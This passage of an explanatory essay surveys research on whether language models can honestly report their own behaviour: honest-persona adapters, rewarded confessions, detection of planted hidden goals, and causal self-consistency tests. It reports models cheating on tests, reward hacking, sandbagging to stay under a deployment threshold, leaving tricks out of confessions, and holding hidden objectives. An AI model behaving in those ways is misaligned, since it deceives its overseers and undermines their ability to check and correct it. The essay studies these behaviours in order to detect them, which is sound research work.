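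They also tried to train a separate "honest-only" persona into the same model, but each persona picked up some of the other's habits. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping the honest persona in an adapter that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the persona can't change the behaviour it reports on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reports that this method detected 96% of cases in a version of the hidden-goal test built on a Llama model. That figure isn't comparable with the 36%, because the adapter's review ends in a pass or fail, while the Haiku model had to describe its tendency.

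### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from good work. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and is then asked for a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so a model that earns a reward by cheating keeps it and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

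On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must have been higher. If the model misbehaved in half of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier than fooling the scoring model, even though the scoring model doesn't know the right answer. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns more reward. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of convincing the scoring model, an honest confession earns more whenever its chance is higher. A model that has cheated can usually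 manage this by pointing to the evidence.

In one experiment that supports the argument, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the scorer was bad at counting. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, which made the scorer worse at spotting failures. The same scorer also judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100% in cases where the model had failed.

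Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. The training mostly helped when the model had misbehaved, making it more likely to say so outright. But results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

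Most of the other failures happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't make up for this kind of ignorance. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may honestly answer everything developers ask but leave out a problem they didn't think to ask about.

In a discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, commenters objected that this is the human simulator again. If an answer contains a trick that no human reader would notice, a confession that leaves it out will look complete. One commenter supposed that the scorer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the trick by itself, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. The model would then score better by leaving out the trick and confessing to something minor. The developers replied that they were giving the scorer more computing power and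 penalising omissions heavily. That should help with tricks the scorer can understand, but the objection still seems right about tricks it can't.

A confession about a finished answer may not need self-knowledge, since another model could read the same answer and list its faults. But the model that wrote the answer can also use the stored results of its earlier computation. Barak and colleagues ask whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about other models' answers. They had not tested this, but the comparison would be a good test of whether confessions use information that another model lacks.

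### A trained way of talking about oneself

Developers deliberately train chat models to describe themselves in certain ways, so any answer a model gives about itself may come from this training and not from the state it describes. The forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that when a training example asks for something introspective, the model almost always has to copy what an AI in the training text would say, whatever it might observe in itself. A model capable of introspection might therefore learn never to use it when asked. The post acknowledges that reinforcement learning could reward introspection when it helps.

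Li, Phuong and Tan may have seen an effect of such training. Their fine-tuned model was better at reporting a hidden objective than at reporting that its behaviour was harmful. This may be partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful, but the researchers also suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to apply words like "unsafe" to itself.

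Training a model to confess can create the opposite problem, because a confession can be a learned formula, just as a denial can. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on seven hidden behaviours, the share of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%. For the behaviours it almost never identified correctly, more than 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to stop fine-tuned models from falling back on standard self-descriptions. They first calculated a direction, v, for what a model had learned in fine-tuning by comparing its activations on up to 500 of its own training examples with those on the same number of ordinary prompts. Lindsey calculated his concept vectors in much the same way. They then trained an adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour. One part of the loss pushed the activations towards v while the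 model answered, so that the learned behaviour stayed active. Another part kept the model from acting out the behaviour, for instance by replying in French instead of saying that it sometimes does so.

The adapter detected all seven behaviours and reported false ones about half as often as Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. Replacing v with a random direction produced no correct reports, so the adapter wasn't just making the model more talkative. But many of the training answers began with words like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which presuppose that there is something to report. The method also needs the data that gave the model its habit, and an auditor could read that data directly. Kutsyk and Zieliński say the reports still add something, because they also described broader bad behaviour that wasn't obvious from the data.

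### Which answers can anyone check?

Researchers can create or measure many facts about a model, which makes self-reports easier to check than answers about things no human knows.

| Question | How to get the right answer | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Look it up | Very little |
| Is the diamond a fake? | Swap it before asking | Tricks nobody has thought of |
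| Will a new drug cause harm in 30 years? | Wait 30 years | Anything needed sooner |
| How often does the model pick the cheaper kettle? | Run it on several hundred pairs | Conditions nobody tested |
| Which concept did someone inject? | Ask the person who injected it | Activity nobody injected |
| Did the price cause this choice? | Change the price and run the model again | Causes nobody varied |

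The advantage is greatest for planted facts, such as a concept injected into the model. Developers can also plant some facts about the world, for example by swapping the diamond themselves, but only facts that people already know how to bring about. They can't make a drug cause harm 30 years from now to see whether a model predicts it.

We can know what a model has learned to say or do without knowing what it believes. The post *Did you lie* describes a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may now believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. The post surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Cooney, Africa and Irving therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs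 they verified, which they describe in *Did you lie?*, the paper on the same work.

This makes measured habits less useful for teaching honesty than they seem. A trainer can count how often a model gives in to pressure, but the model may not know the figure. Training it to state the figure would then resemble the experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to call its own answers false even though it believed them. Those labels were also correct, yet most of the carry-over disappeared. Training on the figure could likewise teach a model about its habits without making it more honest.

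Self-reports are hardest to check where developers would most like to rely on them. If a model developed a goal by accident, nobody has a record of it, and ordinary testing may miss it if it affects behaviour only in rare circumstances. The main reason to trust the model's report is then that models have correctly reported planted goals, but an accidental goal may take a different form inside the model.

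### Causal self-consistency

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, proposes calling a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". This means that the model's self-descriptions must match its behaviour or mechanisms, and that changing the descriptions should change the behaviour, and vice versa. The model must also do this better than a second model with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

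Li's example is a model that diagnoses patients but tends to agree with whatever illness the user suggests. A self-consistent model would say that the user's suggestion is influencing its diagnosis. If developers trained the model not to defer to suggestions, it should also stop saying that they influence it. If they instead trained it to say that it considers only relevant symptoms, it should start to ignore suggestions.

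A good way to detect learned formulas is to check whether a model's descriptions of itself change when its behaviour does. A standard description of a helpful assistant might fit the retailer's model by luck, but it wouldn't change if the retailer retrained the model to prefer expensive kettles. The test doesn't require knowing the model's beliefs, and it also works for habits that nobody planted, as long as someone can measure and change them. In a version of this test, Binder and colleagues changed how GPT-4o answered prompts and found that its predictions of its own answers partly changed to match. Atkinson and colleagues compared which internal parts of a model matter for choosing and for reporting, which can add evidence that the two share a cause.

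The requirement that behaviour follow descriptions is less useful for this purpose. If training a model to call itself impartial makes it impartial, its developers have found a way to control it but haven't learned whether it knew what it was like before. Li wants this effect partly because it would make models more predictable and easier to correct. She also accepts that training may be unable to enforce consistency under every possible change.

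Even a model that passes in both directions might not represent its behaviour as its own. A constant push towards risk can change both a model's choices and its self-description, as the gambling experiments showed. Comparing the model with an outsider would help detect this only if the outsider could not learn the same thing from the model's inputs and outputs. The test will also miss a hidden goal that affects the model only under a condition nobody has thought to vary, because the model's description and behaviour will agree in every trial.
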